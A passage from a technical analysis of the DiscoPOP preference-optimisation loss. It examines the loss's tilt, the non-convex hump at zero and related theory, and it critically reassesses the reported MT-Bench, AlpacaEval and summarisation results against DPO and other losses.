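| 20 | −0.013 | 1.37 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| 40 | −0.006 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 1.07 |

AdamW largely cancels any factor common to all pairs, such as PADLL's 0.9, so the change from top to bottom of each column matters more than the column's overall scale. PADLL doubles the multiplier for correctly ranked pairs. DiscoPOP raises it by 61% at a distance of 10 from zero, but by only 14% at a distance of 40. CELL does the reverse, and its multiplier at ρ = −40 is more than four times the one at ρ = 40.

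Compared with DPO, both PADLL and DiscoPOP shift weight towards pairs that the model already ranks correctly. PADLL does this by weakening the push on wrongly ranked pairs, and DiscoPOP by strengthening the push on correctly ranked ones. DPO itself favours wrongly ranked pairs, and at a distance of 20 from zero it pushes the correctly ranked pair 37% as hard as the wrongly ranked one. DiscoPOP raises this to 50% and PADLL to 74%, while CELL lowers it to 18%. PADLL pushes the correctly ranked pair harder than the wrongly ranked one up to a distance of 14, and DiscoPOP does so between the edge of the switching zone and a distance of about 10.

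Lu and colleagues singled out these two losses because they performed consistently well on tasks outside the search. The tilt may explain this, but the researchers trained no model that would isolate its effect. Some of the other results fit that explanation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test in which GPT-4 compares two models' answers, PADLL and DiscoPOP beat DPO, while CELL fell below it, as did PFL, which puts extra weight on pairs that the model has in the wrong order. But DBAQL also fell below DPO, although the two losses are almost the same for most of training, so a loss can evidently do worse than DPO on this test for reasons unrelated to the tilt.

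### What the tilt does when judges disagree

The effect of the tilt is easiest to see on a pair of answers that judges disagree about. If a share q of them prefer the first answer, training receives that ranking a fraction q of the time and the opposite ranking the rest of the time. The two rankings give ρ the same size but opposite signs. The average loss is lowest where their gradients, weighted by how often each ranking appears, cancel out.

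For DPO, as the first section explained, this happens where the predicted probability σ(βρ) equals q. DiscoPOP applies the exponential loss to the majority's ranking and the logistic loss to the minority's, provided that the balance point lies outside the switching zone. The condition becomes

q · exp(−βρ) · (1 + exp(−βρ)) = 1 − q

With q = 0.8, the solution is βρ = 1.57, or ρ = 31, compared with ρ = 28 for DPO. At ρ = 31, the predicted probability is 83%. The same calculation for the other losses gives the following predictions.

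| Judges who prefer the first answer | DPO | DiscoPOP | PADLL | CELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62% or 38% | 67% or 33% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 75% | 56% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% | 89% | 70% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 97% | 85% |

DiscoPOP and PADLL exaggerate the majority's preference, and CELL understates it. DiscoPOP exaggerates most when the judges are closely divided and almost not at all when they nearly agree. On an evenly split pair, DPO would keep the reference model's relative probabilities for the two answers. DiscoPOP and PADLL instead have two equally good solutions, each shifting probability toward a different answer, so a model trained with either loss would tend to shift toward one of them.

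Whether this is a fault depends on why the judges disagree. If the minority votes are mistakes, a prediction above 80% may be closer to the truth, which fits GPT-4's idea that PADLL would discount labelling errors. If people's preferences differ, the tilted losses misrepresent them. The calculation also assumes that the model can set ρ freely for each pair and every pair has many judgments. Real preference datasets usually have one judgment per pair, so the effect can only arise indirectly, when similar pairs carry conflicting labels.

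*FocalPO* (2025) proposes a loss with a similar tilt by design. It multiplies the DPO loss by p raised to the power γ, where p is the predicted probability σ(βρ) and γ is an adjustable constant. The multiplier is close to 1 when the model ranks a pair confidently and correctly, and it approaches 0 as the misranking gets worse. With γ = 0.1, the calculated slope is 97% of DPO's at ρ = 40 and 64% at ρ = −40.

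*FocalPO* is named after focal loss, an image-recognition technique that concentrates on difficult examples, but it favors easier ones instead. GPT-4 tried favoring difficult examples during the published run, and the resulting loss scored slightly below DPO. *FocalPO* makes it more plausible that favoring easier examples helps, but it lacks DiscoPOP's sudden switch near zero, so it can't show whether the switch is useful.

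### How the choice of τ changes the loss

The tilt depends on a fast switch, which requires a small τ. The switching zone covers values of βρ between about −4.6τ and 4.6τ. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists defaults of 0.05 for τ and 0.1 for β. With those settings, the zone runs from about ρ = −2.3 to ρ = 2.3, half the width it had in the search.

A larger τ makes more difference. Zare Chavoshi (2025), in *Source code for easydel.trainers.direct_preference_optimization_trainer._fn*, implements equation 5 with the correct signs but sets τ to 1 by default. At that value the formula simplifies to

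f(ρ) = σ(−βρ) · (1 + log(1 + exp(−βρ)))

Both factors fall as ρ grows, so the hump near zero disappears. The slope is DPO's slope multiplied by 1 + σ(βρ)·log(1 + exp(−βρ)), which stays between 1 and 1.37. This multiplier peaks at βρ = −0.54, where pairs are slightly misranked, so the tilt towards correctly ranked pairs also disappears. Training with this default is therefore close to ordinary DPO.

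## The non-convex stretch around zero

Near ρ = 0, the DiscoPOP loss rises as ρ grows, whereas the four losses compared in the first section all fall. The hump is only 0.09 high and covers less than 4 units of ρ, but every preference pair starts at ρ = 0, so it reverses the direction of the first gradient. Lu and colleagues called this surprising and suggested that it might help training.

### A step between two curves

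At ρ = 0 the logistic loss is log 2 = 0.693 and the exponential loss is 1. DiscoPOP follows the logistic loss to the left of zero and the exponential loss to the right, so it has to climb from the lower curve to the higher one, a step of 0.307. Both curves slope downwards, which would offset the climb if the switch were slow. But the weight of the exponential loss goes from 10% to 90% between ρ = −2.2 and ρ = 2.2, and over that range the logistic loss falls by only 0.11 and the exponential loss by 0.22, too little to offset it.

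Subtracting the 0.307 difference in height from the exponential loss would not change how that loss trains a model on its own, because a constant does not affect the slope. In a blend the constant does matter, because the weights change with ρ. If GPT-4 had subtracted 0.307 from the exponential term, the two curves would have met at zero and the blend would have fallen everywhere. Outside the switching zone, its slope would have been practically the same as DiscoPOP's.

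PADLL's loss also jumps at zero, but the jump is vertical, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. DiscoPOP spreads the change over several units of ρ, and PyTorch, which computes the gradients, differentiates the changing weight along with the two losses. Treating the weight as a constant during differentiation would also have removed the upward slope.

### The slope at zero

Write z for βρ, s for the weight σ(z/τ), L for the logistic loss and E for the exponential loss. The loss is (1 − s)·L + s·E, and the product rule gives

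df/dz = (ds/dz)·(E − L) + (1 − s)·(dL/dz) + s·(dE/dz)

At z = 0 the weight is ½ and grows at a rate of 1/(4τ). The gap E − L is 1 − log 2, and the slopes of L and E are −½ and −1. Therefore

df/dz at zero = (1 − log 2)/(4τ) − 3/4

The first term comes from the shift in weight from the lower curve to the higher one, and the second from the downward slope of both curves. With τ = 0.05, the first term is 1.534 and the second subtracts 0.75, so the slope at zero is +0.784, compared with −0.5 for DPO. The slope at zero is positive whenever τ is below about 0.102. From there until τ reaches about 0.11, the loss still has a slight hump to the left of zero, and above that it falls everywhere.

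Multiplying by β gives the slope per unit of ρ. The table compares the two losses at β = 0.05.

| ρ | DPO slope | DiscoPOP slope |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.028 | −0.025 |
| −3 | −0.027 | −0.011 |
| −2 | −0.026 | +0.008 |
| −1 | −0.026 | +0.033 |
| 0 | −0.025 | +0.039 |
| 1 | −0.024 | +0.014 |
| 2 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 3 | −0.023 | −0.031 |
| 5 | −0.022 | −0.037 |

Every pair starts training at ρ = 0, which is almost the worst point because the upward slope is steepest at ρ = −0.3. The first gradient for a batch is the slope at zero times the average gradient of ρ, so DiscoPOP's first gradient is DPO's multiplied by −1.57. Descending this gradient favours the rejected answers. AdamW largely cancels the difference in size, so a first step with DiscoPOP would be nearly the opposite of a first step with DPO.

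Lu and colleagues describe this as "negative gradients at the starting point". The derivative of the loss at ρ = 0 is positive for DiscoPOP and negative for DPO, so the phrase makes sense if "gradient" means minus the derivative, which is the direction in which training moves ρ. At zero, training raises ρ under DPO and lowers it under DiscoPOP.

The curvature at zero also has an unusual sign. The approximation by Tang and colleagues from the first section requires a negative slope and a positive curvature there. DiscoPOP's curvature with respect to βρ is 5/8 − 1/(4τ), or about −4.4, so both signs are reversed. However, the approximation describes DiscoPOP well only when ρ is within about 1 of zero.

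The loss rises between ρ = −2.37 and ρ = 1.44. It is non-convex between about −0.3 and 4.7, where its slope decreases as ρ grows. The version with the lowered exponential term is also non-convex, even though it falls everywhere.

### A single pair

Suppose that training uses one pair, that the model can set its ρ freely, and that each step is small. Training starts at ρ = 0, where the loss is 0.847 and increases with ρ. Training therefore lowers ρ until it settles at −2.37, a local minimum where the loss is 0.786. To move from there to large positive values, ρ would have to pass a local maximum of 0.878 at ρ = 1.44. Beyond that maximum the loss falls towards zero, but it stays above 0.786 until ρ reaches about 4.8.

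For the pair in the first section, with reference log-probabilities of −120 and −105, the trained model might end with −121.2 and −103.8. The chosen answer's log-probability would have fallen by 1.2 and the rejected answer's would have risen by 1.2. The ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's would be about a tenth of its original value, since exp(−2.37) = 0.093. From the same starting point, DPO would keep raising ρ for as long as training continued.

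### How training gets past the hump

In practice, most pairs get past the local maximum. When Lu and colleagues examined the training pairs of a small model that had learned to write positive film reviews from IMDb data, 92% lay to the right of it. They did not measure how the pairs got there, so the explanation below is inferred from the formula and the training settings.

Consider first how narrow the hump is. In an answer of 400 tokens, an average change of 0.01 in each token's log-probability adds up to 4, which is more than the distance between the minimum and the maximum. Ordinary training produces much larger changes. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-gemma-dpo*, the page for a DPO model trained from the same starting model on the same dataset, gives an average reward margin of 1.755 on held-out pairs. The margin is βρ, so at β = 0.05 the average ρ was 35, about nine times the width of the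 rising stretch. (Both answers had lost probability, the chosen ones 72 units of log-probability on average and the rejected ones 107.)

According to the same page, 77% of held-out pairs have a positive ρ. If the values were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 48, and only about 2% of pairs would lie on the rising stretch at the end of training.

The spread of ρ matters because pairs share the model's weights, so an update computed from one batch changes ρ for every other pair too, by different amounts and sometimes in different directions. Suppose ρ is normally distributed around zero and an update shifts every value equally. With no spread, the average slope is +0.039 and the update lowers ρ. With a standard deviation of 3, the average slope is roughly zero, because the pairs outside the rising stretch cancel those on it. With a standard deviation of 5, it is −0.011,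 and training raises ρ as intended. The hump can therefore keep ρ from rising for a single pair, or for many pairs with similar values, but not for the whole set once the values have spread out by a few units.

The spread should come quickly. Each update uses only 128 pairs, so successive batches can move the weights in different directions. Near a minimum, the average gradient shrinks, and plain gradient descent would slow down and settle. AdamW rescales the gradients, so the differences between batches can still produce sizeable steps there.

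The learning-rate schedule has the opposite effect. The Hugging Face page for the DiscoPOP run, *zephyr-7b-gemma-log_ratio_modulated_loss*, lists a learning rate that rises gradually over the first tenth of training, about ten updates, so the earliest steps are too small to jump the hump. The average ρ probably dips below zero at first, then starts to rise after the pairs spread out. If so, getting past the hump takes up part of an already short run.

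Some pairs may also keep a negative ρ. Lu and colleagues plotted training statistics for DPO, the hinge loss, PADLL and DiscoPOP. DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy, measured as the share of held-out pairs with a positive ρ, even though it had scored well on MT-Bench. The hump could explain the low accuracy, since it pushes pairs with a slightly positive ρ back below zero. DiscoPOP's emphasis on pairs that are already in the right order could also explain it.

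Training is not guaranteed to get past the hump, which gets wider in units of ρ as β gets smaller. One of the IMDb runs, at β = 0.01, seems to have stayed on the wrong side of it.

### Curriculum and randomness

Lu and colleagues write that the hump is "potentially helpful for introducing a curriculum or for stochasticity", but they don't explain how either would work.

Because all pairs share the model's weights, the loss could produce a curriculum, an order of training in which a model learns easy examples before hard ones. If a pair's preference agrees with many others, updates from those others carry it over the hump at ρ = 1.44, and its own gradient then pushes toward the chosen answer. A pair that agrees with few others stays below that point, where its own gradient pushes toward the rejected answer or is close to zero. The model would then learn common patterns first and exceptions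 later, if at all.

The trouble with this account is the first few updates, when no pair has crossed yet and every gradient points the wrong way. In the explanation above, the noise between batches has to start the movement. This could be the stochasticity the DiscoPOP paper refers to, though the hump only makes the start of training more dependent on that noise and doesn't create it.

They tested neither idea. A natural control would be the version with 0.307 subtracted from the exponential term, which has no hump but keeps DiscoPOP's tilt towards correctly ranked pairs. If it scored as well as DiscoPOP over several runs, the hump would be an accident of the search. If it scored worse, one of the two ideas might be right. The MT-Bench scores from the search are too noisy to settle this.

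### Does the hump filter out noisy labels?

Lu and colleagues did test a third hypothesis, that the local minimum catches pairs with noisy or incorrect labels, so that the model does not learn from them. They looked at the IMDb pairs, where a separate sentiment classifier had scored every answer. The difference between two answers' scores shows how easy the pair is to judge. If it is small, the two answers are about equally positive, and the label is more likely to be arbitrary.

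*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* groups the training pairs by whether they fall between the two stationary points. The 1.35% of pairs between the points had an average gap of 0.981, compared with 3.9 for the pairs outside. The paper takes this as empirical support for the hypothesis.

The published table of these results has two apparent mistakes. The first is in the units. The table gives the stationary points as βρ = −2.3714 and βρ = 1.44012, but the loss values beside them, 0.786 and 0.878, are for ρ = −2.37 and ρ = 1.44 at β = 0.05. At βρ = −2.37 the loss would be 2.46. In units of βρ, the points are −0.119 and 0.072. If the authors applied the printed limits to βrho when they counted pairs, they counted a region twenty times as wide as the rising stretch, and fewer than 1.35% of the pairs were on the stretch itself.

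The second mistake changes the interpretation. The table appears to swap the averages for the pairs to the left and right of the stretch.

| Position of the pair | Share of pairs | Average gap as printed | Average gap if exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the minimum | 6.22% | 4.086 | 1.141 |
| Between minimum and maximum | 1.35% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Right of the maximum | 92.43% | 1.141 | 4.086 |
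| All pairs, calculated from the rows above | 100% | 1.32 | 3.86 |

The paper's overall average of 3.861 can be calculated from the exchanged rows but not from the printed ones. The exchanged rows also give the average of 3.9 for all pairs outside the stretch. The confidence intervals support the exchange too, since the interval around 4.086 is narrower than the one around 1.141, as one would expect if 4.086 came from the much larger group.

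It is much more plausible that the two averages were swapped than that the two percentages were. Swapping the percentages would make the arithmetic work equally well, but 92% of the pairs would then lie to the left of the minimum, which would mean that training had failed. Swapping the averages also fits the data, because pairs with a large gap should be easier for a model to rank correctly.

With the averages exchanged, the pairs to the left of the minimum have an average gap of 1.141, which makes them almost as hard to judge as those on the rising stretch, where the average is 0.981. The p-value printed with the 1.141 is 4.29%, so the difference between the two groups is barely significant at the usual 5% level. Low gaps are typical of all the pairs that the model had failed to move past the hump, and those on the rising stretch differ little from the rest.

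DPO might well show the same pattern. When two reviews are about equally positive, training a model to prefer positive reviews does little to separate them, so their ρ will be small or negative under any sensible loss. Isolating the hump's effect would require the same count for a model trained with DPO, which the paper does not include.

The choice of region is also odd for a filter. The gradient moves a pair between the two stationary points left towards the minimum, so the pair is not trapped between them. Trapped pairs would collect on both sides of ρ = −2.37, and half of that neighbourhood is in the left group. Further left, DiscoPOP has the same slope as DPO, so it pushes a mislabelled pair at ρ = −10 just as strongly. A loss that filtered out confidently misranked pairs would weaken this push. PADLL halves it, and the Savage loss removes almost all of it. At most, DiscoPOP can ignore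 a small group of pairs within a few units of zero.

### What theory allows

Until recently, there was little theoretical guidance on non-convex preference losses. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out how far DPO's ingredients can change before the method loses its theoretical basis. That basis consists of a model of how people choose, which in DPO is the Bradley-Terry model, and a proper loss. A loss for predicted probabilities is proper if predicting the true probability gives the lowest average loss.

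Their main theorem allows DPO's logistic loss to be replaced by any function of βρ, convex or not, that falls strictly as ρ grows. For every combination of such a function with a choice model in which the probability of choosing an answer rises strictly with the answer's lead in reward, there is a strictly proper loss that links the two. The first version of the paper, *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization* (2025), already stated the condition on the function, admitting non-convex losses "provided they are strictly monotonic".

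The proof shows why direction matters and convexity does not. Let p be the probability that the choice model gives to the rejected answer, so that p falls as ρ grows. Rewrite the preference loss as a function ℓ(p). For this to be half of a proper loss, there must be a matching function for the opposite outcome. Zhou and colleagues construct one, and when ℓ is differentiable its slope is −((1 − p)/p)·ℓ′(p). The pair is proper if an associated curve φ, with second derivative

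φ″(p) = ℓ′(p)/p

is convex. This holds when ℓ increases with p, which means that the loss falls as ρ grows. The curvature of the original function does not appear in the condition.

DiscoPOP fails this test because, on its rising stretch, ℓ′ is negative and φ has the wrong curvature. If the true probability lay in that range, predicting it would locally maximize the average loss instead of minimizing it. The theorem therefore covers many non-convex losses, but not one that rises at zero. It covers the version with the lowered exponential term and DiscoPOP with τ = 1, the default in Zare Chavoshi's code, since both losses decrease everywhere.

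An excluded loss may still work well. Zhou and colleagues note that non-monotonic functions are central to some extensions of DPO, and cite the paper that introduced IPO. But IPO's squared loss rises only after a pair has moved a chosen distance from its starting point at zero, and at zero it still pushes pairs in the right direction. DiscoPOP's loss already rises before any pair has moved, and no part of the method depends on that rise.

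A loss can pass the test and still behave badly. The version with the lowered exponential term has the same tilt as DiscoPOP, so by the calculation in the previous section it would still exaggerate narrow majorities. The theorem guarantees that some matching function exists for the opposite outcome, but ordinary preference training uses the same function to score both orders of a pair, and that function may not match itself.

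Zhou and colleagues also ran what they call a toy experiment with a non-convex loss that satisfies their condition. It equals the exponential loss until a pair is misranked by a set amount, then levels off towards a ceiling, a, so badly misranked pairs produce a small gradient instead of a very large one. They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on this loss for 200 updates of 8 pairs each, and a Gemini model compared its answers on AlpacaEval with those of a model trained on the plain exponential loss. The model trained on the non-convex loss won 53.0% of comparisons with a = 3, 54.5% with a = 6 and 44.6% with a = 10.

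The loss with a = 10 is the closest to the exponential loss, matching it down to βρ = −1.6, so its result should have been the closest to 50%. It was the furthest away, which suggests that chance accounts for much of the variation. The experiment shows that a model can train on a non-convex loss without an obvious collapse. However, the bend in the loss affects pairs that are already badly out of order, and at ρ = 0 the loss has the same downward slope as the exponential loss. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a hump at ρ = 0, where training starts.

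## Scores on chat and summarization tests

Lu and colleagues compared models trained with DiscoPOP and DPO on MT-Bench, which had guided the search, and then on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a summarization task. DiscoPOP scored slightly above DPO on both chat tests and about the same on summaries. But the scores of two models both trained with DPO also differed, often by more than DiscoPOP's lead.

### MT-Bench

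The table gives the MT-Bench scores for the known losses and the seven new ones. The last column gives each loss's difference from DPO in total points over the 160 graded answers.

| Loss | Score out of 10 | Points above or below DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 7.978 | +14.5 |
| AQL | 7.953 | +10.5 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | +8.5 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | +7 |
| CELL | 7.925 | +6 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | +4.5 |
| PFL | 7.900 | +2 |
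| DPO | 7.888 | 0 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 7.881 | −1 |
| Squared (IPO) | 7.84 | −7.5 |
| DPO, official Zephyr 7B Gemma | 7.810 | −12 |
| KTO, adapted to pairs | 7.603 | −45.5 |

DiscoPOP ranks sixth among the seven new losses. It scores 0.028 higher than DPO, but DPO would have been ahead if the judge had marked five of DiscoPOP's answers one point lower.

The table has two DPO models because Lu and colleagues trained their own and also listed Hugging Face's official one. Both used the same loss, starting model and preference pairs, but their scores differ by 0.078. That is nearly three times DiscoPOP's lead over DPO and equals the gap between the best and worst of the seven new losses. Some of the difference between the two DPO models may come from how they were tested. Hugging Face lists the same score, 7.81, on its model's page, so Lu and colleagues may have copied it instead of grading the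 model again.

The judge adds some noise to the scores. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) reports that one model often gets different grades on the same MT-Bench question. Averaging over 160 answers removes much of this noise. *SGDPO* (2025) describes a direct check in which researchers sent identical answers to a GPT judge twice. The MT-Bench results stayed fairly consistent, while the AlpacaEval 2.0 results varied notably more. This check doesn't measure the noise from the model writing different answers on a retest, or from a second training run producing a slightly different model.

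### The best of about a hundred scores

Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours candidates that were lucky as well as good. The luck does not carry over to a new test, so the winning scores overstate how good the winners are.

The noise can be estimated from three pairs of nearly identical training runs. DPO and the margin loss differed by 0.18, PADLL and its version with a margin by 0.33, and the two DPO models by 0.08. These gaps suggest a standard deviation of about 0.16 for a single score. The estimate is crude because it rests on three pairs, one of which includes the winner of its run.

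If all hundred losses were equally good and their scores varied by this much, the best score would be about 0.40 above the true value on average, and the sixth best about 0.25 above it. DiscoPOP's lead of 0.028 is much smaller than either figure. The real candidates were not equally good, so the top scores would be overstated by less than this, but the overstatement would have to be very small for DiscoPOP to keep its lead.

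Chance is also enough to explain the best score in the actual search, 7.978. Leaving out the faulty label smoothing, the 13 other scores in the published run average 7.70, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The highest of a hundred random draws from a normal distribution with that average and spread would typically be about 8.1.

Lu and colleagues report one MT-Bench score for each loss. They could have reduced the problem by retraining the finalists with new random seeds, which determine the order of the data and other random choices. Five new runs for each of the seven losses and for DPO would have taken about 20 hours, plus testing. That might have revealed a badly overrated loss, but it could not have confirmed DiscoPOP's lead of 0.028. With noise of 0.16 per score, that lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 250 runs of each loss.

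### How AlpacaEval 2.0 computes a win rate

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, each needing a single answer, though Lu and colleagues give the number as 841. The tested model and a baseline model, by default GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It receives the two answers in random order and returns the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model as good as the baseline scores 50%.

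Such judges are known to favor longer answers. AlpacaEval's documentation compares several automatic judges with the majority opinion of human annotators. An earlier GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority on 69% of pairs, slightly more often than a single person did (66%). A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed on 62%.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model could raise its win rate by changing the length of its answers. Compared with its normal answers, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible.

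Their remedy is a regression, a formula fitted to the judge's preferences:

P(win) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ)

Here θ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. The second term is the effect of length, where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the effect. The tanh function flattens for large values, so each further increase in length counts for less. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ adjusts its effect for the tested model.

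The length-controlled win rate is the average of P(win) with d set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

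### AlpacaEval results

Lu and colleagues used two baselines, GPT-4 and the model from which their training started. The table gives win rates in percent, and LC stands for length-controlled. The raw win rates have standard errors of about 1 point against GPT-4 and 1.3 against the starting model. With length control, these fall to about 0.65 and 0.35.

| Loss | GPT-4 | GPT-4, LC | Starting model | Starting model, LC |
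|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.23 | 12.81 | 78.72 | 63.34 |
| DPO, official | 11.99 | 14.73 | 75.75 | 59.88 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 10.67 | 13.16 | 75.05 | 59.67 |
| KTO | 12.57 | 13.58 | 78.81 | 62.76 |
| DBAQL | 10.68 | 11.41 | 72.06 | 54.40 |
| AQL | 11.11 | 13.63 | 76.34 | 60.94 |
| PADLL | 14.07 | 14.89 | 81.10 | 64.14 |
| AQFL | 13.63 | 15.55 | 79.32 | 64.41 |
| CELL | 10.27 | 12.26 | 71.75 | 57.48 |
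| DiscoPOP | 13.21 | 14.78 | 79.27 | 65.18 |
| PFL | 8.15 | 10.67 | 68.27 | 56.14 |

The losses rank very differently on AlpacaEval than on MT-Bench. DBAQL has the highest MT-Bench score but the lowest length-controlled win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval. KTO has the lowest MT-Bench score in the table but beats DPO on three of the four AlpacaEval measures.

Length control lowers every win rate against the starting model, which implies that preference training made the answers longer. For both DPO and DiscoPOP, it removes more than half of the advantage over the starting model, measured in log-odds. Against GPT-4, length control raises every win rate, so the trained models' answers were probably shorter than GPT-4's.

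In their introduction, Lu and colleagues cite the rise in win rate against GPT-4 from 11.23% to 13.21%, or about 16 more wins in 805 comparisons. The next table compares DiscoPOP's lead over DPO with the gap between the two DPO models. Its standard errors are calculated from the published ones, assuming the two models' errors are independent.

| Measure | DiscoPOP minus DPO | Standard error of that gap | Official DPO minus DPO |
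|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1.98 | 1.41 | +0.76 |
| GPT-4, LC | +1.97 | 0.94 | +1.92 |
| Starting model | +0.55 | 1.77 | −2.97 |
| Starting model, LC | +1.84 | 0.44 | −3.46 |

Neither of DiscoPOP's raw leads reaches twice its standard error. All the models answered the same instructions, so comparing them on each instruction might give smaller standard errors, but the paper does not include this comparison.

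DiscoPOP's length-controlled lead over DPO is just over twice its standard error against GPT-4 and over four times its standard error against the starting model. However, the official DPO model scores 14.73% against GPT-4, about the same as DiscoPOP's 14.78%. Against the starting model, DiscoPOP beats the official DPO model by 5.3 points, and the gap between the two DPO models is larger than its lead over the other one. Whether DiscoPOP's length-controlled lead is close to zero or several points therefore depends on the choice of DPO model.

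DiscoPOP ranks first on only one of the four measures, the length-controlled comparison with the starting model. Lu and colleagues call the differences among DiscoPOP, PADLL and AQFL insignificant except on that measure. Even there, DiscoPOP leads AQFL by only 0.77, or 1.6 standard errors.

### What the standard errors leave out

AlpacaEval calculates the standard error of a raw win rate from the spread of preferences across instructions. This accounts for the choice of instructions, and for randomness in the judge and the model's answers, since both add to the spread. It doesn't account for variation between training runs, because a run that happens to produce a better model raises the win rate on many instructions at once, which the spread doesn't show.

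*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured the variance between training runs by repeating a run with only the seed changed. It used a different kind of training, with a fixed test and no randomness in the model's answers. The variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually quote.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports raw AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for two preference losses, using three seeds for each. The win rate was 33.83% for one loss, with a standard deviation of 1.40 between seeds, and 38.19% for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.48. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.40, two runs of the same loss typically differ by about 2 points, which is as large as DiscoPOP's lead over DPO against GPT-4. The variation is probably smaller at win rates near 13%, but unlikely to be negligible.

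The length-controlled standard errors also appear to omit uncertainty in θ, the model's general advantage. The length-controlled win rate is an average of values from the fitted formula, and its standard error would miss this uncertainty if it came only from the spread of those values across instructions. That would explain why the errors against the starting model are only about 0.3, when the raw errors for the same 805 comparisons are about 1.3. DiscoPOP's clearest lead would then be less certain than it looks, even before allowing for the seed.

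### Win rates in 2026

These win rates date from 2024 and are low by current standards. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, trained Gemma-2-9b-it, a newer Google model that could already follow instructions. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 66.90% after DPO. It was 78.22% after DPOP, a variant that can also penalise the reference model's own answer to a prompt. (DPOP is unrelated to DiscoPOP, which Sun did not test.)

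DPO alone scored 12.81% in Lu and colleagues' experiment and 66.90% in Sun's, so most of the increase must come from the newer starting model and its training data. Only comparisons within one experiment can reveal much about the loss function.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

For the summarization test, Lu and colleagues trained new models on the TL;DR dataset, which contains Reddit posts and pairs of summaries that people had compared. They used the first 10%, about 8,000 pairs. The starting model and training settings were the same as before, and each run took about an hour and a half on four GPUs.

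The trained models then summarised 694 test posts, and a GPT-4 judge compared each summary with either the one that people had preferred in the dataset or one by the starting model.

| Loss | Human-preferred | Human-preferred, LC | Starting model | Starting model, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 88.27 ± 1.07 | 82.82 | 54.38 ± 1.52 | 54.64 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 83.02 ± 1.29 | 63.41 | 53.03 ± 1.52 | 54.11 |
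| KTO | 85.34 ± 1.18 | 80.26 | 51.15 ± 1.54 | 50.0 |
| DBAQL | 84.71 ± 1.21 | 78.68 | 52.55 ± 1.52 | 55.14 |
| AQL | 81.87 ± 1.32 | 68.89 | 46.00 ± 1.54 | 50.0 |
| PADLL | 88.54 ± 1.05 | 76.13 | 55.34 ± 1.52 | 55.64 |
| AQFL | 85.03 ± 1.22 | 76.23 | 49.56 ± 1.53 | 50.38 |
| CELL | 86.33 ± 1.14 | 73.72 | 50.35 ± 1.52 | 51.90 |
| DiscoPOP | 87.63 ± 1.10 | 81.88 | 53.46 ± 1.52 | 55.10 |
| PFL | 79.84 ± 1.35 | 69.23 | 44.12 ± 1.52 | 44.57 |

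DPO beats DiscoPOP on three of the four measures. The raw gaps are 0.64 and 0.92 points, equivalent to about four and six posts. Each is less than half its standard error, so the two losses are indistinguishable on this test. Lu and colleagues describe DiscoPOP as slightly below the top performers here, although they claim "state-of-the-art performance" and successful transfer to new tasks in their abstract.

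The test also left little room for the losses to differ. The DPO-trained model's summaries beat the human-preferred ones 88% of the time but beat the starting model's only 54% of the time. The starting model must therefore already have beaten most of the human-preferred summaries, and preference training added little.

The length-controlled figures need more caution than the raw ones. Lu and colleagues print all their standard errors as 0.00, explaining that the values were below 0.001. With 694 posts and raw errors of at least 1 point, such precision is not credible. The likely cause is that the researchers dropped the difficulty term from the formula because they had no difficulty estimates for the new posts. Without that term, and with d set to zero, the formula gives σ(θ) for every post, so the values have no spread and the standard error calculated from them is zero.

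KTO and AQL both have a length-controlled win rate of exactly 50.0% against the starting model, although AQL's raw win rate is 46%. An exact 50% means that θ is zero. Dubois and colleagues' fitting procedure penalises large coefficients, and the penalty may have pushed θ to zero in both cases.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out another weakness of length control. The regression can estimate the effect of length reliably only if a model produces both long and short answers, and AlpacaEval does not check for this. If nearly all of a model's summaries were longer than the human-preferred ones, the regression would have to extrapolate to estimate the model's win rate at equal length. Length control lowers every win rate against the human-preferred summaries, by as much as 20 points for the hinge loss, so the trained models' summaries probably were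 longer. Small gaps in length-controlled win rates, such as DiscoPOP's lead of 0.46 over DPO against the starting model, are weak evidence of a real difference.

### Why the researchers chose DiscoPOP

DBAQL scored highest on the search's own measure, but Lu and colleagues chose between PADLL and the log-ratio modulated loss, the two losses that did consistently well on further tasks. They named the log-ratio modulated loss DiscoPOP because of its "unconventional properties and performance".

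PADLL scored higher than DiscoPOP on MT-Bench and on six of the eight AlpacaEval and TL;DR measures. Many of these differences are within the evaluation error, so it was reasonable to prefer DiscoPOP. But the scores alone favored PADLL, so the unusual shape of DiscoPOP's loss must have been a major reason for the choice.

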